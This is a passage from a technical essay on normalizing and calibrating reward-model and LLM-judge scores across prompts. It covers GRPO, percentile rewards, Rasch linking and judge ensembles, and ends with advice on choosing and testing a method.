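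Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation makes each response's advantage depend on the option set. If a third response with a reward of 10 is added to a group with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of the response with reward 1 falls from 1 to −0.59, and training discourages it.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives questions different weights in training, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. When answers are either right or wrong and the model is right with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is small for very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it increases their weight. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean and omits the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the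 resulting advantages differ only by a constant factor (8/7 for groups of eight) from those of an older method that compares each response with the average of the others.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact difference for large groups. Dr. GRPO increases the average success rate $p$, whereas GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so under GRPO an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much at 1 percent as at 50 percent. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every question, but they weight questions differently during training.

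The imbalance is much smaller in small groups. At a success rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no right answer, and a group with identical rewards has no effect on training. Averaging over the possible groups gives a weight of $\mathbb{E}[s]/(p(1-p))$, where $s$ is the standard deviation within a group.

| Success rate | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight |
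|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

With groups of eight, the hardest questions in the table get only about 1.4 times the weight of the middling ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses a different problem with small groups. Only groups that contain both right and wrong answers affect training, and these groups overstate the model's success rate on hard questions. If the true rate is 1 percent, mixed groups of eight average about 13 percent right answers. A right answer is then on average 0.87 above the group mean, although it is 0.99 above the model's true average. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

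Noise is a more serious objection when the rewards come from a reward model. The difference between 0.50 and 0.51 may be only noise, but GRPO gives it the same effect as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language-model agents, derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update. For a given amount of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

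Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argues that dividing by the standard deviation makes training more efficient because it adjusts the size of each step to the local curvature of the objective. Ge proves that, under mild conditions, training converges faster with this normalization than with none. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than not dividing or using one standard deviation for all prompts. The advantage appeared midway through training, when the variances had come to differ more between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results of the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

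Ge's results are a good reason to consider the division, but they concern training speed, not how much an improvement on each prompt matters. When responses are scored as right or wrong, the unit is already the same for every prompt, and a developer who cares about the average success rate doesn't need to discard it. With a reward model, the division removes both arbitrary differences in unit and real differences in how much the responses vary.

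### An offset that depends on format

Offsets cancel in training only if every response to a prompt gets the same one. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this condition can fail. Suppose that in the preference data, every response to a request for an academic paper is a paper, and every response to a request for a brief is a brief. No comparison includes both a paper and a brief, so nothing in the data prevents the reward model from giving papers a large bonus. When the policy later answers a request for a brief with a paper on the right topic, the bonus may raise the paper's score above that of a proper brief, in which case training teaches the policy to write papers whatever the user requests.

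Wang, Shi and colleagues add a small output layer, the bias head, that reads the prompt and predicts the average score $C$ of its responses. They add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss in proportion to

$$\big(r(x,y_w) - C\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y_l) - C\big)^2,$$

and subtract $C$ from the scores during reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave a technology article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. The model trained with the penalty gave the article −5.76 and the advertisement −4.19, which is the right order.

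The subtraction can't explain this reversal. The bias head computes its value at the last token of the prompt, before any response, so subtracting it shifts the scores of the article and the advertisement by the same amount. By the argument above, the subtraction doesn't change the optimal policy either, though it may make training less noisy. The improvement must come from the penalty's effect on the reward model during training, or from chance differences between the two training runs.

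For a pair of scores separated by a gap of $d$, the $C$ that minimizes the penalty is their midpoint, which gives a penalty of $d^2/2$. The penalty therefore discourages large gaps, which may limit how strongly the model rewards any one feature. It does not determine the level of the scores, because adding the same amount to both scores and to $C$ leaves the penalty unchanged.

Wang, Shi and colleagues report promising gains over ordinary training and combine the method with corrections for response length. But they expect prompts to have similar average scores once the bias is gone. This assumes that the responses are about equally good on every prompt, so the corrected scores would be a poor basis for filtering. Developers could also address the cause of the bias by collecting some comparisons in which one response has the wrong format. Wang, Shi and colleagues' analysis supports this,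 since the format-dependent bias reduces to an ordinary prompt offset when the responses to each prompt are diverse enough.

### Percentiles against a reference model

Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's score with a calibrated reward, the probability that the response beats one from the reference model to the same prompt, counting ties as half a win. This reward stays the same under any change that preserves the order of a prompt's scores, such as adding an offset, changing the unit, or stretching high scores and compressing low ones. Adding candidates does not change it either, because each response is always compared with the reference model's.

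A policy's win rate against the reference model is the average calibrated reward of its responses, so maximising that average maximises the win rate. Balashankar and colleagues prove that some further transformation of the reward is optimal when users sample several responses and keep the best, and they propose practical transformations. They tested these on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate judge to decide the winners. Their method improved win rates by up to 3 to 8 percent over other training methods when several responses were sampled during testing. With no further transformation, it at least matched the best existing methods on ordinary win rates and beat them on the two Anthropic datasets.

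Percentiles discard how good the responses are and how far apart they are. As with scores learned from best-of-$N$ pairs, their distribution is the same on every prompt. If few of the reference model's own responses tie, their percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The normalising constant in the optimal policy is then also the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$$

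With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy beats the reference model 90 percent of the time on every prompt and moves equally far from it each time. It changes as much on a prompt where all the reference responses are nearly perfect as on one where most are dangerously wrong. Filtering by percentile has a similar drawback. If the candidates come from the reference model, keeping everything above the 70th percentile keeps about 30 percent of the responses to each prompt, however good or bad they are overall.

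Knowing the constant is useful in training, however. Direct preference optimization compares pairs of responses partly because $Z(x)$ is unknown and cancels within a pair. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses percentile rewards so that the constant is known exactly and training can use one response at a time. But the percentile must still be estimated. With 20 reference responses, the estimate for a median response has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and every response that beats all 20 gets the same value.

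Percentiles also depend on the reference model. Replacing it with a better one lowers most percentiles, by different amounts on different prompts.

### Anchoring scores to labelled quality

A developer who needs to know whether a response is good, not only whether it beats its rivals, needs a standard from outside the comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a few broad labels for this. Its reward model is a language model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The response's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely rating. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4.

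The basic version trains only on preference pairs, maximising the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. This training doesn't make the scale from 1 to 9 absolute, because ratings of 2 and 1 satisfy the objective as fully as ratings of 9 and 8.

In the anchored version, annotators also label responses as bad, normal or good, and training moves the corresponding ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Training can still use pairs without these labels. The researchers measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on tiers of quality that GPT-4o and human checkers had verified. The error was 26.7 percent for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6 percent after training on pairs, and 5.2 percent with anchoring.

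Anchoring had mixed effects on within-prompt ranking. For the same model, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 67.3 percent on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent on RewardBench. The paper suggests that noisy labels caused the drop, since an AI system had produced most of the general-purpose labels, with only simple manual correction. Anchoring improved every measure on role-playing conversations, which humans had labeled more carefully.

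The method assumes that "good" means the same thing for a proof as for a poem. The calibration test can't confirm this assumption because it pools all prompts, so overconfidence on one kind of prompt could offset underconfidence on another. Reporting calibration error separately for each kind of prompt would be more informative. WildReward's labels, which come from users' reactions, need the same check.

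### Linking judges through shared items

Exam boards have a related problem when different examiners mark different candidates. Suppose examiner 1 gives Ann 1.0 and Ben 0.5, while examiner 2 gives Ben −0.5 and Cara 0.8. Ben's two marks suggest that examiner 2 is stricter by 1.0, so Cara would have received 1.8 from examiner 1, which is higher than Ann's mark. This adjustment is valid only if Ben's work was the same both times and examiner 2 is equally strict with everyone.

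Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, apply this idea to language models with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. Two LLM judges decide whether each response satisfies a series of yes-or-no criteria. The log-odds of a yes are

$$\theta_{mq} - \gamma_j - \delta_r - \phi_q,$$

where $\theta_{mq}$ is the quality of model $m$'s response to question $q$, $\gamma_j$ is the judge's severity, $\delta_r$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $\phi_q$ is the difficulty of the question. Every model answers every question and both judges assess every response, so shared items connect the whole dataset. The researchers set the average severity and both average difficulties to zero.

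The method's calibrated scores kept nearly the same order when the researchers added Gemini as a third judge, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even though Gemini was stricter by up to 2.47 on the log-odds scale.

It is much less suitable for comparing responses to different questions. Each response has its own $\theta_{mq}$, so raising $\phi_q$ and every model's quality on that question by 1 leaves all the predictions the same, which is the prompt offset again. Setting the average difficulty to zero fixes only one constant for the whole set of questions. The remaining offsets depend on a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers small. If the penalty weights all the numbers equally and five models answered, the fit attributes five sixths of a question's average level to the question and one sixth to the quality of the responses, whatever the true explanation. Fitting a single ability for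 each model instead would make question difficulty measurable. But subtracting that difficulty would then show how well a response did for a question that hard, which is closer to improvement over a reference than to quality.

Calibration doesn't change the order of models on a single question, since they share the same judges, criteria and difficulty, but it can change the overall order. On a combined measure of trustworthiness and resistance to flattery, Mistral Large 3 was second of five models by the share of criteria satisfied but fourth after calibration. All five models had the same judges and questions, so the drop probably comes from averaging log-odds, which gives more weight to near-perfect and near-zero results than averaging percentages does.

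Wang, Huang and colleagues also average scores for different traits, such as empathy and creativity. They argue that the traits share a scale because the same models, questions and judges appear in each fit. But each trait has its own set of criteria, and the average difficulty of each set is fixed at zero by convention, so an easier set for empathy would raise every model's empathy score. Shared models can link two tests that measure the same ability, but it isn't safe to assume that the empathy and creativity criteria do.

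### Calibrating several judges to one target

Teams often average the scores of several reward models or LLM judges, hoping that their errors will cancel. The raw scores may have different zeros and units, so *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) first puts them on a common scale. It subtracts a mean from each judge's scores and divides by a measure of spread, both estimated on data not used for training or testing.

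Converting judges' scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them, because ranks discard the size of the differences. Suppose one judge puts response A narrowly ahead of B, with estimated qualities of 0.90 and 0.89, and another puts B far ahead, at 0.80 against 0.40. Adding the ranks gives a tie, although B's average quality is 0.85 and A's is 0.65. Afrin and Shihab recommend learning how each judge's scores relate to a common target, for example with isotonic calibration. Isotonic calibration fits a curve that estimates the average target value at each score and never falls as the score rises.

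Adjusting each judge's scores with a single mean, spread or curve does not remove that judge's prompt-specific offsets. For example, a judge that scores only poetry too low will still do so after the adjustment. Afrin and Shihab separate these offsets from errors that vary between responses to the same prompt. Those errors can also change which response wins.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give if confident responses really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality. The same reasoning applies to a prompt offset that all the judges share.

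Shared errors seem to be common. In one set of tests, four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. In another, Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of five judges gave a right answer on 10 percent of the problems, while perfect choices would have given one on about 37 percent. Averaging five judges was about 3 percentage points better than using one, and none of the more elaborate weightings clearly beat the plain average. These figures concern choices within a prompt, so they don't show how well the calibration works across prompts.

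The calibration target may be the weakest part of the method. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families as possible measures of quality. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer calibrating judges for essays could therefore get opposite results depending on which of the two supplied the target. Known answers provide an independent check for mathematics, but essays require human ratings under a stated standard.

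### Choosing and testing a method

To choose among these methods, a team should first write down what it will do with the scores and what result would count as success. "Make the scores comparable" is too vague to test, so the team needs a goal like "keep 30,000 of 100,000 responses so that the average expert rating is as high as possible."

The team can then work out which changes in the scores should not affect the decision by imagining changes in the responses themselves. Suppose every response to one prompt became better by the same amount. A filter should then keep more of those responses, because more of them are good enough, so a method that removes all differences between prompt means would discard useful information. The choice of the best response to a single prompt should stay the same, so subtracting a mean is harmless there. The team can also consider what should happen if the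 quality gaps on one prompt doubled, or if the options included another response that nobody would choose.

| Method | Has no effect on the result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's mean | Prompt offsets | Differences in average quality between prompts don't matter |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | Prompt offsets and units | Differences in spread don't matter either |
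| Percentile against a reference model | Any change that keeps a prompt's order | Only the chance of beating that model matters |
| Ratings anchored to quality labels | None guaranteed | The labels mean the same on every prompt |
| Rasch linking | Each judge's overall severity | Severity and difficulty simply add, and shared items keep their meaning |
| Calibration of several judges | Each judge's overall zero and unit | The target is valid and the calibration data resemble later use |

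If none of these assumptions fits, collecting some comparisons between responses to different prompts may be worth the cost.

The team should next test the remaining methods, including raw scores, on outcomes not used in training or calibration. For the filter, it could have experts rate all the responses to several hundred new prompts by one standard, use each method to select the same number of responses, and compare the average ratings of those selected. All responses to a given prompt should go into either calibration or the test, to avoid the kind of leakage that invalidated Kirin's first result. Several hundred prompts may be too few to distinguish similar methods, and halving the width of the uncertainty intervals takes roughly four times as many.

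The team should judge a method by an outcome that matches the decision the scores will be used for. A test of average ratings is weak evidence of how well a fixed threshold works, so for a threshold the team should measure the share of accepted responses that are bad, separately for each main kind of prompt. For reinforcement learning, it should train small policies with each version of the reward and have people or reliable checks assess the results, because the reward model's scores aren't a fair measure of a policy trained to raise them.

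A successful test applies only to the conditions it covered. New kinds of prompts bring score offsets that the test did not measure. A new reference model changes all percentiles and improvements calculated against it. A different set of candidates changes group-normalized rewards and the scores from judges that evaluate candidates together. To detect changes in scoring, the team can keep a fixed set of rated responses and rescore it whenever the reward model or its instructions change. That set will not reveal changes in the incoming prompts, so the team also needs fresh ratings from current data.
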